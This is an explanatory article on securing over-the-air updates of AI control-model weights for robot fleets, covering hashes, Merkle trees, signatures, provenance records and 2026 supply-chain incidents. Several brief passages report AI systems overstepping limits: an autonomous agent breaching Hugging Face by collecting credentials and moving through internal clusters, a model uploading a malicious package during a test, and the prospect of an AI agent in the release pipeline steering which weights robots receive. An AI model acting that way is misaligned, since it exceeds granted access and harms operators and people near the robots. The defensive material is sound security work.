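# Verifying AI model weights against known-good hashes before over-the-air updates to robot fleets

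## Model weights, hashes, signatures and robot updates

Many newer robots run a control model, a neural network that turns camera images, sensor readings and instructions into movements. The network's learned numbers, called weights, are stored in one or more files. Robot makers improve the model by training it further and sending the new weights to robots already in use, usually over a network (an over-the-air update). Anyone who can swap those files along the way can change how every robot in the fleet behaves. One defence is to record a short value, called a hash, computed from the exact files that passed testing. Each robot computes the hash of the files it received and compares it with this known-good hash before running them.

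### The control model and its files

The usual design today is the vision-language-action model. An early example, *RT-2* (2023), took a network trained on web images and text and trained it further to output robot actions directly. *OpenVLA* (2024) is an open model of the same kind with 7 billion parameters (individual weights), trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. It has three parts, each with its own weights: a visual encoder that turns camera images into lists of numbers, a small projector that converts those lists into a form the language model accepts, and a language model that outputs the robot's actions.

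The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) locates such a model's competence in "frozen weights" rather than in a program that someone could inspect. An engineer can check ordinary robot code by reading it, but nobody can read through 7 billion numbers and notice that an arm will now behave differently near a person. So a robot maker has to settle for checking whether these are the same files that the testers had.

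The reference page *OTA Model Update* describes a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model from one point in training, as a weights file plus a small file called stats.json. A file of that name typically holds the averages and ranges that the software uses to scale the sensor readings going into the model and the movements coming out. Someone could make a robot reach too far by editing a few numbers in that file, without changing the weights. The company therefore has to approve and check the files as a set, which requires a manifest, a list of every file in the release with its hash.

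The example used throughout is a company with 2,000 robots, each running its own copy of a 7-billion-parameter control model. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights take up 14 GB, and sending them to the whole fleet means moving 28 TB. The model is mid-sized by current standards. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared control models built on networks of 2 billion to 552 billion parameters. At 2 bytes per parameter, the largest of those networks would take up about 1.1 TB.

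### How an update reaches a robot

In a typical update, the training cluster saves a checkpoint and engineers test it in simulation and on a few real machines. If they approve it, a build system packages the files, writes the manifest, obtains a signature and puts the package into storage. A fleet server, which tracks the version each robot should run, then notifies the robots that a new version is available.

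*OTA Model Update* describes the steps the robot takes. The robot downloads the checkpoint, verifies its SHA-256 (a widely used hash function) hash, and loads the new weights into memory while the old ones are still in use. The control software switches to the new weights between two prediction cycles, so the robot doesn't have to stop moving. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also treats release and activation as separate events. The gap between them gives the robot time to check the weights before using them.

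Some systems update much faster. In *SOP* (2026), a system from the robot maker AgiBot, a cloud trainer publishes new weights every 25 training steps. Robots fetch them within seconds or tens of seconds and switch to them between tasks. To keep transfers small, the trainer sends only the weights that changed, about 780 MB. This pace leaves little time for a person to test and approve each version, which someone must do before its hash can count as known-good.

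The weights may also never reach the robot. *Rollback* (2026) describes a system that sends versioned snapshots to a computer beside the robots, which runs the model for them. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, the model ran on cloud servers. In both cases, the machine running the model has to perform the same checks.

Many companies update their robots less systematically. Bensoussan, who builds update systems for robot fleets and so has a commercial interest, reports that at young robotics firms someone often drives to the customer's site and pulls the code onto each robot by hand. Nobody signs the code, and eventually the fleet is running four versions and no one knows which robot has which.

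### What a hash guarantees

A cryptographic hash function takes input of any length and returns a value of fixed length. SHA-256 returns 256 bits, or 32 bytes, whether the input is a one-line note or 14 GB of weights. Changing one bit of one weight produces, in practice, a completely different value. There are more possible files than possible hashes, so some files must share a hash. Security depends on nobody being able to find such files. NIST, the US standards institute, lists several properties that a good hash function should have, two of which matter for robot updates.

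Second-preimage resistance means that, given one file, nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash. This protects a release after approval, because an attacker would have to build a harmful file that matches the recorded hash of the tested weights. With an ideal 256-bit hash function, that would take around 2^256 attempts.

Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find any two different files with the same hash. The attacker can choose both files, which makes the search easier because each new attempt can match any earlier one. The expected work drops to about 2^128 attempts, which is still infeasible. If the function were weak enough for an employee to find collisions, the employee could prepare a harmless weights file and a harmful one with the same hash, submit the harmless one for testing, wait for its hash to go on the approved list, and then ship the harmful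 one, which every robot would accept. Researchers have been able to produce colliding files for the older function MD5 since 2004, so it is unsuitable for verifying weights.

Rogaway and Shrimpton, in *Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics*, define collision resistance and second-preimage resistance separately and work out how they relate. Collision resistance is the stronger property, since anyone who finds a second preimage has also found a collision.

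### Checking one piece at a time with a Merkle tree

A plain hash of a 14 GB file has an awkward feature, which is that the robot cannot compare anything until it has the last byte. A Merkle tree gets round this. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, describe the construction: split the data into chunks, hash each chunk separately, then hash the results together in pairs until one value remains. With four chunks of 3.5 GB each, where H is the hash function and | means joining two values end to end:

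- h1 = H(chunk 1), h2 = H(chunk 2), h3 = H(chunk 3), h4 = H(chunk 4)
- h12 = H(h1 | h2) and h34 = H(h3 | h4)
- root = H(h12 | h34)

The root represents the whole file. If the robot already has the root from a source it trusts and chunk 3 arrives first, the server sends h4 and h12 with it. The robot hashes the chunk to get h3, combines that with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and compares the result with its root. If they match, chunk 3 is genuine, and the robot has verified it without the other three chunks. The robot doesn't have to trust h4 and h12 either. To get a false chunk accepted, the server would have to find inputs that lead to the same root, which means finding a collision somewhere in the tree.

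The number of accompanying hashes grows slowly as the number of chunks increases. If the company cuts its 14 GB into 3,500 chunks of 4 MB, each chunk needs at most 12 accompanying hashes, or 384 bytes. Changing one chunk requires recomputing only the hashes between it and the root. Implementers have to mark chunk hashes and pair hashes differently, for example with a different first byte. Otherwise, an attacker could present the 64 bytes of h12 | h34 as a complete one-chunk file, and the root would match.

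### Signatures, and the difference between approved and tested

A signer creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Signing schemes operate on a short value, so the signer first hashes the data and then signs the hash. Gan and Ghodsi describe Sigstore, a widely used system for signing software, as working this way. The recipient recomputes the hash and checks the signature against it. For a release of several files, the company can sign the manifest. The robot checks that one signature, then compares each file's hash with the one in the manifest.

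A signature is no stronger than its hash function or the mathematics of its signing scheme. The mathematics became an active concern on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so a robot maker cannot tell from the announcement whether its machines' signing scheme is affected. NIST's post-quantum standards, which include signature schemes, are not affected.

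Even if the cryptography is sound, a valid signature shows only that a person or system with access to the private key approved the file. A known-good hash check shows that the file is identical to the one that passed testing. In a well-run company, a file that passes one check usually passes the other, but exceptions arise easily. For example, a company might train three candidate models and have its build system sign all of them so that the test robots will load them. If only the second passes testing, all three still have valid signatures, as does last year's release, which the company withdrew after a fault.

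| File that arrives at the robot | Signature check | Known-good hash check |
|---|---|---|
| The tested and approved release | passes | passes |
| The release, damaged or altered in transit | fails | fails |
| A signed candidate that failed testing | passes | fails |
| A withdrawn release with its old signature | passes | fails, if the list is current |
| A harmful file signed by an intruder | passes | fails, if the intruder cannot change the list |
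| A release whose hidden fault the testers missed | passes | passes |

Most of the difficulty is in meeting the conditions in the right-hand column. If the server that supplies the weights also supplies the expected hash, the comparison catches download errors but little else, because whoever controls the server can change both. If the robot accepts any list of known-good hashes signed with the same key as the weights, someone who can misuse that key can get past both the signature check and the hash comparison.

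Neither check can cover the last row. When Google announced the first stable version of a library for signing models, it similarly said that its guarantee holds if the training infrastructure is trustworthy and uncompromised. A hash identifies a file, but testers have to judge whether the file is any good.

### Who might substitute the weights

Gan and Ghodsi consider an outside attacker who intercepts files in transit, alters them in the user's own storage, or takes over the hub that hosts them. A robot with a trustworthy known-good hash would detect the altered file in all three cases.

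Insiders are harder to stop, because their access is legitimate. Gan and Ghodsi cite the case of an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance. An employee at a robot company might be able to put a sabotaged file through the normal build and signing process.

Google says that building an AI application usually involves training a large base model, adapting it to a task and embedding it in a product, and that different teams or even different companies tend to handle each stage. A robot maker that starts from another company's base model therefore inherits whatever was done to it earlier. The robot's hash check can't detect tampering that happened before the model was approved.

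The newest threat is an AI agent with access to the build system. In July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion carried out entirely by an autonomous agent at the company, which runs one of the main sites for publishing and downloading models. The agent used a malicious dataset to run code on a processing machine, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. OpenAI later said that one of its models was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models, but Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the intrusion did yield write access to some source-code repositories.

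An AI agent may also be given a role in the update process. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents keep the records of a robot model's development and recommend whether to deploy it, hold it or roll it back, while people confirm the consequential decisions. An agent in that position could influence which weights the robots get without breaking in.

### Why a fleet raises the stakes

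All 2,000 robots in the example run the same weights, so a harmful change to the weights file would reach all of them, possibly within the hour. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) lists update channels among attackers' likely targets. Other shared systems carry a similar risk. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that an attacker with a certificate taken from one Shark robot vacuum could send commands to others in the same cloud region, until the manufacturer fixed the problem in July 2026. The researcher who found the flaw, which did not involve model weights, had tested it only on two vacuums of his own.

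A robot can also hurt someone. The same article covers a new public database of robot vulnerabilities, whose compilers judged that 81 of 255 robot-specific entries could seriously affect physical safety.

Companies can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it in stages. *OTA Model Update* suggests sending new weights to a single robot and watching it for 24 hours before updating the rest. This should catch a model that is plainly worse than the old one, but it is much less effective against a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular input, such as a certain object in view of the camera. If that input didn't appear during the trial, the test robot would work normally and the other 1,999 robots would receive the same weights.

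## Why a valid firmware signature can still deliver bad weights

Firmware is the software a manufacturer installs on a device to start it and run its hardware. A robot maker that already signs its firmware can use the same system to sign the weights of a new control model to protect it, but a valid signature can't show who used the key or whether someone altered the files before they were signed.

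An attacker can get bad weights signed without breaking the signature scheme. They can steal the private key, alter the files before an uncompromised build server signs them, or obtain a certificate in another company's name. The attacker may also be an employee who signs releases. In all four cases the robot finds a valid signature, so detecting the fraud requires other evidence.

### A stolen key

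An attacker who has a copy of the private key can sign weights on their own computer, and the robots will accept them as a genuine release. The company can detect this if its signing system records every signature it makes, because a file signed elsewhere will have no matching record. To find such files, the company has to collect the hashes of the files the robots actually received and compare them with the record.

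Theft of a signing key is hard to confirm because copying the key leaves the original in place. On 31 March 2026, an automated workflow that helps sign OpenAI's Mac apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a programming library (OpenAI, 2026). The workflow had access to a signing certificate. OpenAI could not easily confirm whether the certificate had been stolen, so it asked users to update their apps to guard against the unlikely risk that someone would distribute a fake one. A robot maker in the same position would have to decide whether to replace the trusted key on 2,000 machines without knowing if it had been stolen.

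The attackers had reached OpenAI's workflow indirectly. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), an analysis from Google's threat intelligence group, reports that someone used social engineering to take over the library maintainer's account and used it to publish the malicious versions. Those versions were available for less than three hours, but the library has over 100 million downloads a week, many of them by automated systems. AI models can upload malicious packages too. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that one of its models had done so to a public software repository during a test.

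Vanderlee and Carrera recommend keeping signing keys in hardware security modules, which create signatures on request without releasing the key. This makes the key much harder to copy, but an intruder who controls the server connected to the module can still use it to create signatures.

### An honest key on a compromised build server

An intruder who can change the files just before signing does not need a copy of the key. The build server signs the altered files as usual, and the signing record shows a normal entry at a normal time. Comparing the robots' files with that record would reveal no mismatch.

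In early May 2026, the Russian security company Kaspersky (2026) found that the official website for DAEMON Tools, a Windows program that opens disk-image files as if they were discs, had been distributing altered installers since 8 April. Attackers had changed three program files, all of which carried the digital signature of the developer, AVB Disc Soft. DAEMON Tools said the interference occurred "within our build environment" and that it had released a clean version on 5 May, less than 12 hours after learning of the attack.

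The altered programs were detectable because they contacted a server each time the computer started. The server's address closely resembled the real download site's and had been registered on 27 March. Weights are only numbers, so harmful ones would make no network connections unless their file format can run code when loaded, as Python's pickle format can. The company would instead have to notice that a robot was moving wrongly, which might happen only in a rare situation chosen by the attacker.

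The attackers were also selective. Kaspersky recorded several thousand infection attempts in more than 100 countries, but most machines received only a program that collected information about them. About a dozen, in government, science, manufacturing and retail, received a further backdoor. An engineer who tested the altered version on a spare computer would probably not have seen that backdoor. A robot maker that tests each release on a single machine has the same weakness if an attacker can choose which robots to target.

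The case closest to a robot fleet involves Android tablets. In February 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that Kaspersky had found Keenadu, a backdoor in the firmware of tablets from several brands. Every infected firmware file carried a valid signature, and some tablets had received the backdoor in an over-the-air update. Help Net Security's *Firmware-level Android backdoor found on tablets from multiple manufacturers* explains that someone had linked a malicious library into a core part of Android during the firmware build, so every app loaded a copy of the backdoor when it opened. According to Sophos, the library was disguised as code from the chipmaker MediaTek.

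Kaspersky concluded that the Keenadu backdoor was added during the build and ruled out a compromised update server. The servers were apparently working as intended, delivering files that the manufacturer had signed. Kaspersky found the backdoor in Alldocube iPlay 50 mini Pro firmware dating back to 18 August 2023, about two and a half years before the news broke. Robot makers who buy computing boards with the supplier's software preinstalled are exposed to the same kind of attack, and their own signing procedures would not prevent it.

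### A certificate issued to the wrong party

Some devices store the manufacturer's public key and accept signatures from that key alone. Others rely on a certificate authority, a company that checks who its customers are and issues certificates linking each customer's name to a public key. These devices accept any signature with a certificate from an authority they recognise, though some also check the name. The manufacturer can therefore change keys without changing anything on the device, but a mistake at the authority can let a stranger produce a valid signature.

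DigiCert, a large certificate authority, made such a mistake in April 2026 and described it in an incident report filed with Mozilla. *DigiCert Misissuance via Support-Channel Compromise (Mozilla Bug 2033170)* (NewMaxx, 2026) summarises the report. On 2 April, someone posing as a customer used DigiCert's support chat to send a program in a ZIP file that supposedly contained a screenshot. Security software blocked four attempts to deliver it, but the fifth infected a support analyst's computer. DigiCert found the infection the next day, contained it and considered the matter closed.

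The attacker also infected a second analyst's computer, which lacked the detection software. Through the analysts' sessions, the attacker could open an internal support portal that displayed initialization codes for certificates that customers had ordered but not yet collected. DigiCert says, in a passage of its report reproduced by Parkinsond in *DigiCert*, that such a code and an approved order are enough to obtain the certificate. The attacker collected 27 certificates this way and used them to sign a family of malware called Zhong Stealer. These were extended-validation certificates, for which the authority checks the buyer's identity more thoroughly than usual, and it had properly checked the real customers.

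On 5 April, outsiders who had found the signed malware in circulation began reporting the certificates to DigiCert, which at first treated the reports as routine abuse complaints. DigiCert reopened its investigation on 14 April and found the second computer within three days. Outside reports identified 11 of the 27 certificates, and DigiCert found the other 16 itself. It revoked all 27, along with 33 more whose codes the attacker might have seen.

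DigiCert says it revoked the certificates quickly (Hanspal, 2026, *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware*). That is fair if measured from when the company identified each certificate, since it revoked each one within 24 hours. But the break-in was on 2 April, so the attacker may have had valid signatures for close to two weeks.

Revocation also helps only if devices learn of it. NewMaxx points out that the effect varies by platform, because some check a certificate's status online, others use a stored copy, and some proceed when they can't get an answer. A robot in a warehouse with a poor connection could keep accepting a revoked certificate for some time. Storing the robot maker's own public key on each robot removes the outside authority from the process, and this risk with it, but the maker then has to protect that key and have a way to replace it.

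### An insider who signs

An employee with authority to sign can approve harmful weights without breaking into any system. The signature passes the robot's check, and the signing record shows a routine approval by an authorised person. The company would discover the fraud only if someone compared the signed hash with the test results and found that nobody had tested those files, or if each release required a second person's approval.

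As far as anyone has established, none of the 2026 cases involved a dishonest signer. The intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance interfered with training, before there was anything to sign. Robot makers should still plan for a dishonest signer, partly because the same precautions catch honest mistakes. A signer approving a release sees a file name, a version number and perhaps a hash, but can't inspect 14 GB of weights. If someone has swapped the file and kept the name, even a conscientious signer will approve it unless they check its hash against the one the testers recorded.

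### When the updater fails to check

Kaspersky lists the DAEMON Tools attack alongside attacks on eScan and Notepad++ that it investigated earlier in 2026. A working signature check would probably have stopped the eScan and Notepad++ attacks, so their lesson for anyone designing a robot's update check is different.

eScan is an antivirus product from the Indian company MicroWorld Technologies. On 20 January 2026, it delivered a malicious file to some of its own customers. An intruder had gained access to the configuration of one regional update server and placed the file there, according to a company advisory that SecurityWeek's *eScan Antivirus Delivers Malware in Supply Chain Attack* quotes. Customers in that region could download it for about two hours.

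Reports disagree about the signature on the malicious eScan file. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the security firm Morphisec, which published the first analysis, concluded that the attackers had signed the file with a compromised eScan certificate, which would make this a case of a stolen key. But Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack on eScan antivirus* (2026) calls the signature fake and invalid. *eScan confirms update server breached to push malicious update*, a BleepingComputer article reposted by andytan (2026), says that the certificate appeared to be eScan's but that both Windows and the file-scanning site VirusTotal showed the signature as invalid.

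Kaspersky's version is more convincing, since two separate tools agree with it. It also fits with what Morphisec saw, because anyone can copy the signature from a genuine program and attach it to another. The company's name then appears on the file, but the hash inside the signature no longer matches. eScan's software ran the file anyway, so it must have skipped the check or ignored the result. (eScan disputes much of Morphisec's account and told SecurityWeek that it was consulting lawyers.)

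The malware then interfered with eScan's ability to update itself and wrote the current date into a settings file so the product would appear to have updated recently. eScan could not send a fix in the normal way and had to supply a repair tool through technical support. Harmful firmware could do the same to a robot. In the worst case, the company would have to send someone to each of its 2,000 robots while its fleet server still listed them all as up to date.

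Notepad++, a free text editor, had a weaker updater. Attackers compromised the company that hosted its update server from June to September 2025, according to Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026). After losing the server, they kept working credentials until 2 December and could still redirect selected users to malicious downloads, according to Schneier on Security's *Backdoor in Notepad++* (2026). In its 9 December release notice for version 8.8.9, Notepad++ (2025) acknowledged a weakness in how its updater verified that downloads were genuine. From that version on, the updater checks the installer's signature and certificate and stops if either is wrong.

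The developers had been signing the installer with a certificate from a recognised authority since version 8.8.7, two releases earlier. A signature only offers protection if the software that installs the update checks it and stops when the check fails. This is the easiest of the failures for a robot maker to fix. Its engineers can test for it by changing one byte of a signed weights file, sending the file to a test robot and seeing whether the robot rejects it.

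### How often attackers reach a vendor's update channel

Vanderlee and Carrera assess with high confidence that attackers still rarely tamper with a vendor's source code or update channel. They know of a handful of cases in 2025 and early 2026, mostly espionage that deliberately hit few targets. Attacks through open-source packages are far more common. They cite the Open Source Security Foundation's count of malicious packages, which rose 1,444% between 2024 and 2025.

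Kaspersky, which sells protection against such attacks, describes a surge in them and lists four that it investigated between January and May 2026: the three above and one on the hardware-monitoring tool CPU-Z. That is a lot for an attack this rare, though very few compared with the number of vendors who send out updates.

A robot maker can reasonably conclude that it is unlikely to be attacked this way in any given year, but it should be more cautious about calling the risk small. The count covers only discovered attacks, and Keenadu went unreported for years. One successful attack can also be very expensive. In the most serious case Vanderlee and Carrera describe, attackers got into a developer's computer at a cryptocurrency company, altered the code customers used to make transactions, and stole about $1.4 billion from a single victim. None of these attacks involved robots or model weights,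 so we can't use them to directly estimate how often a fleet like the one in the example would be hit.

### Weights outside the signed area

A robot's firmware signature may not cover its weights, even when nobody has misused a key. On a typical robot computer, code fixed in the processor at manufacture checks the signature on the first program that runs. That program checks the operating system before starting it, and the operating system checks its own files, which are on a part of the disk that is read-only in normal use. This sequence is called secure boot, or the boot chain. If an attacker changes any file it covers, the robot either fails to start or falls back to an older version.

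Model weights are often stored outside the signed firmware, in a separate, writable section of the disk (a data partition) that also holds logs, maps and settings. This is convenient because weights are large and the company may replace them every week while leaving the operating system unchanged for months. The boot chain can't verify that partition as a whole, because its contents constantly change for legitimate reasons and no single signed hash could match them.

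A robot can start up with valid firmware signatures and then load weights that no signature covers. An attacker could replace those weights without access to the build server or the signing key, either by exploiting a flaw in any program that can write to the data partition or by connecting a cable to the robot while it is unattended for a few minutes. The stats.json file, which contains the movement scaling, is probably on the same partition.

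The boot chain runs its checks when the robot starts, but an update can replace the weights while the robot is running. The robot might then use the new control model for weeks before it restarts, and even then the boot chain would check only the operating system.

The company could close this gap by building the weights into the signed operating-system image. Every retrained model would then require a full system update, and the robot would need room for a second 14 GB copy if it keeps the previous system as a fallback. The integrity of the weights would also depend entirely on the server that builds and signs the image. The Keenadu backdoor was inside the signed area of the tablets it infected, so the boot chain protected it along with the legitimate software.

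### When a hash check adds protection

Vanderlee and Carrera advise organisations to validate the signatures and hashes of updates against values that the vendor provides. NewMaxx suggests approving software by its hash where relying on signatures is risky. This advice would have helped users of Notepad++, because the attackers controlled the download but not the developers' own records. It would have done little for users of DAEMON Tools if the developer had computed its published hashes on the same build system after the attackers had made their changes, since those hashes would have matched the altered files.

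A simple formula shows how much depends on this. Suppose an attacker tries to get harmful weights onto the fleet. Let c be the chance that a single break-in defeats both the signature check and the hash check. If that doesn't happen, let p_s be the chance that the attacker gets past the signature check by some other route, and p_h the same for the hash check. The chance that harmful weights get through both is then

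c + (1 − c) × p_s × p_h

The numbers here are invented for illustration. If p_s and p_h are both 2%, the results for different values of c are:

| Chance that one break-in defeats both checks (c) | Risk with the signature check alone | Risk with both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00% | 0.04% |
| 0.1% | 2.10% | 0.14% |
| 1% | 2.98% | 1.04% |
| 5% | 6.90% | 5.04% |

If the two checks share no weakness, adding the hash check cuts the risk by a factor of 50. With a 1% chance of a shared failure, it cuts the risk by less than a factor of three, to 1.04%, and nearly all of that comes from the shared failure. Making the hash check ten times harder to defeat on its own would then lower the risk only to 1.00%, while cutting the chance of a shared failure to 0.1% would lower it to 0.14%. If one system produces both the signature and the hash, adding the hash check does not lower the risk, whatever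 the chance of someone breaking into that system.

Most of the protection therefore comes from the independence of the two checks, so a company should reduce c before it strengthens either check. The formula still slightly underestimates the risk because it multiplies p_s by p_h as though the two were unrelated, when an attacker skilled enough to defeat one check is probably better than average at defeating the other.

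Nobody can measure c directly, but a company can list everything the two checks share, such as administrators, cloud accounts, login systems and backups. Putting the hash list on a second server adds little protection if the same password opens both servers, since an intruder who collects credentials, as the agent at Hugging Face did, could then reach both.

Notepad++ has since moved partway towards independent checks. According to ThaiCERT's *Notepad++ Enhances Update Security with “Double-Lock” Mechanism to Mitigate Supply Chain Threats*, version 8.9.2 checks both a signed installer from GitHub and a signed file from the project's own website. An attacker who takes over only one of the two sites can no longer push a false update. The protection this gives against a break-in at the developers' end depends on where they keep the signing keys, since one computer that held them all would be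 a single point of failure.

The code that compares the hashes is part of the robot's software, so an intruder who can sign firmware could send out a version that skips the comparison and then deliver any weights they liked. To prevent this, the robot has to require the same independent approval for firmware as for weights.

Weights are easier to verify than ordinary software because they can pass through the build server unchanged. A build server turns source code into new files, so developers have no earlier copy of the finished program to compare with the result. With weights, the testers can hash the exact files they tested, on their own machine, and publish the hash by a route that the build server can't alter. If someone then changes the files on the build server, the signature will be valid but the hash won't match. This works only if any conversion, such as compressing the weights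 to fit the robot's processor, happens before the tests.

A list kept in this way would expose a swap made with a stolen key, on a compromised build server, or by a dishonest signer, as long as the attacker couldn't also change the list. But if Keenadu was already in the firmware a manufacturer tested and approved, the hash of the backdoored version would have gone onto the list as known-good.

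## Recording a model's path from training data to release

A known-good hash identifies the files that passed testing but doesn't show how they were made. Google argued in 2023 that a model's users need to know how it was produced, because inspecting the finished model can miss tampering. A robot maker can keep that history as a series of signed records, which the standards call attestations, with one for each step from training data to release. Each record identifies the step's inputs and outputs by their hashes. Since one step's output is the next step's input, the records form a chain that anyone with the signers' public keys can follow backwards.

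### What to record at each step

For the example company, the chain might look like this:

| Step | What the company hashes | Signer | Inputs named in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | every recording, combined in a Merkle tree | data-processing server | raw recordings, outside datasets |
| Code and settings | training code, settings file, list of software versions | code repository, after a colleague's review | previous version of the code |
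| Base training | each checkpoint | training cluster | dataset, code and settings, previous checkpoint |
| Fine-tuning | adapted weights and stats.json | training cluster | base checkpoint, robot dataset, code and settings |
| Conversion | files in the form the robot loads | conversion server | fine-tuned weights, conversion tool |
| Testing and release | test report and manifest | lead tester | converted files |

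If a company builds a Merkle tree over its training demonstrations, the dataset record needs to hold only the tree's 32-byte root. For 970,000 demonstrations, the number OpenVLA used, 20 more hashes (640 bytes) are enough to prove that a particular demonstration was in the set. After an accident, the company could show an investigator one recording and prove that the model had trained on a set containing it, without handing over the rest.

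A training record needs more detail about the code and settings than a version number. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) says the record should cover the dataset versions and how the run sampled from them, the exact code and libraries, the learning-rate schedule, the random seeds, the type of GPU and its driver version, and a hash of the logs. It is a position paper with no test results, but its list is a sensible starting point. The hardware belongs on the list because the same code can produce different weights on a different GPU.

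A checkpoint record has to cover the weights, the run's position in the dataset and the state of the optimiser, the algorithm that calculates how much to adjust each weight. The cluster needs all three to resume a run, and an attacker who altered the dataset position or the optimiser state could steer the rest of the training. The widely used Adam optimiser keeps two running averages for every parameter, so with 4-byte numbers throughout, a full checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 84 GB, and 200 of them would take up 16.8 TB. Many companies would delete most of their checkpoints and keep the hashes, but nobody can rerun training from a deleted checkpoint.

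Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular job, often starts from another company's weights. Google wrote in 2023 that the available record formats needed more work to describe pretrained models and datasets. If a base model came without records, its documented history begins on the day the robot maker downloaded it, and the company should note that in its own record. Tan and colleagues propose an automatic gate that quarantines a model with too little supporting evidence until someone supplies more or approves an exception.

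### The conversion step

Many machines run a quantized copy of the trained weights, which stores each number in fewer bits to save memory. Quantization produces a different file with a different hash, so a signature on the original weights doesn't show which quantized file to accept.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantized language models. None recorded the full build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used for the conversion. Liu and Tsai then tried to repeat the conversion for four repositories, but could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published information. Once they added two missing details, a compiler setting and a recipe giving the precision of each part of the model, they reproduced seven of the eight target files exactly.

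If the company that converts the model signs the result, the signature shows who made the quantized file but not whether they made it from the approved original, as Liu and Tsai point out. To check that, someone else has to repeat the conversion and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai found one compiler setting that produced identical files on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

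The example company has an easier job if its conversion only rounds 4-byte numbers to 2 bytes, turning 28 GB into 14 GB. The software rounds each number separately, so any computer that follows the same rounding rule gets the same bits. A second machine under different administrators can repeat the whole conversion and sign its own record.

### A signed record and a swapped checkpoint

in-toto is an open framework for signed records of how people produce software. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* sets out the main fields: the subject (the files that the record is about, with their hashes), the predicate type (what kind of claim it is) and the predicate (the claim itself). Two simplified records for the example model might look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

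```
RECORD A
subject:         control-model-v12       sha256 7c1e
predicate type:  fine-tuning
predicate:
  inputs:        base checkpoint         sha256 a94f
                 robot dataset root      sha256 3b07
                 training code           commit 51d2
                 settings file           sha256 e8c0
signer:          training cluster

RECORD B
subject:         control-model-v12-2byte sha256 f60b
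predicate type:  conversion
predicate:
  inputs:        control-model-v12       sha256 7c1e
                 conversion tool         sha256 09ad
signer:          conversion server
```

In a real record, the signature sits in an outer wrapper around the other fields.

Suppose an intruder replaces the fine-tuned checkpoint in storage with a false one, whose hash is d233, before the conversion. The conversion server hashes the file it reads, so record B lists d233 as its input. Someone tracing the release back from record B looks for a signed record whose subject is d233, finds none and rejects the release. Giving the false file the right name doesn't help the intruder, because in-toto matches files purely by hash. Changing d233 back to 7c1e in record B would invalidate the conversion server's signature, and creating a fine-tuning record for d233 would require the training cluster's key.

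The swap would succeed if the intruder controlled the conversion server. They could convert the false checkpoint, falsely list 7c1e as the input and sign the record with the server's key. The chain would look complete, because an input hash is only the signer's claim about what it used. Repeating the conversion on the second machine would expose the swap, since rounding the real checkpoint would not produce the false file.

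The company's checking rules also have to specify which hash functions to accept and which key may sign each step. A record can list several hashes of the same file, and in-toto treats two lists as matching if any one hash agrees, so accepting MD5 alongside SHA-256 would let through a different file with the same MD5 hash. If any valid key can sign any step, an intruder on the data-processing server can sign a fine-tuning record.

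### What SLSA adds

in-toto leaves the contents of the predicate open. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification that supplies standard contents and a scale for how far to trust them. SLSA divides the record into a description of the build and details of the particular run. The description covers the settings that a user can change, which the recipient must check, and the dependencies, meaning the files that went into the build. The run details identify the builder: the platform, with all the software, hardware and people that the recipient trusts to run the build and record it honestly. The recipient must accept only specific pairs of signer and builder, which settles the question of which key may sign which step.

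SLSA was designed for ordinary software, but Google proposed applying it to models by treating training as a build, the training data as a dependency, and the weights as the output.

SLSA's *Build* page sets out the scale's four levels. Level 0 has no requirements. At level 1, a record exists but is trivial to forge. At level 2, a hosted platform generates and signs the record, which protects the files against tampering after the build. Level 3 is meant to stop tampering during the build, including by insiders. The platform must keep runs from influencing one another and keep the signing key out of reach of user-defined steps. At a robot maker, a researcher's training script then can't read the key that signs the record of its run.

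The ByteDance case shows why the difference between levels 2 and 3 matters. In October 2024, the company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It said its commercial products were unaffected and reports of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were greatly exaggerated. At level 2, a cluster could put a valid signature on sabotaged weights, because the sabotage happens before the signing. At level 3, one person's job shouldn't be able to interfere with another's. Someone could still sabotage a run they were authorised to change, but the altered code or settings would appear in the record under a different hash, which a reviewer would have to notice. The latest version of the specification, which SLSA (2025) released in November 2025, adds a separate track for how developers write, review and manage source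 code.

SLSA has a serious gap for trained models because it requires only a "best effort" at listing dependencies, even at level 3. A trained model's dependencies include its dataset, so a training record could omit some of the data and still meet the standard. A robot maker can set a stricter rule and reject any training record that lacks the hash of the complete dataset. It may also have to harden its own training cluster, because the ready-made platforms Google suggested in 2023 were for training runs that don't need GPUs, and training a 7-billion-parameter model takes many.

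*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format for linking records of an AI model's training data, weights, quantization, deployment and each output. Every record contains the hash of the one before it. The document is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, and such drafts carry no IETF endorsement. The first version, dated 31 March 2026, expired on 2 October.

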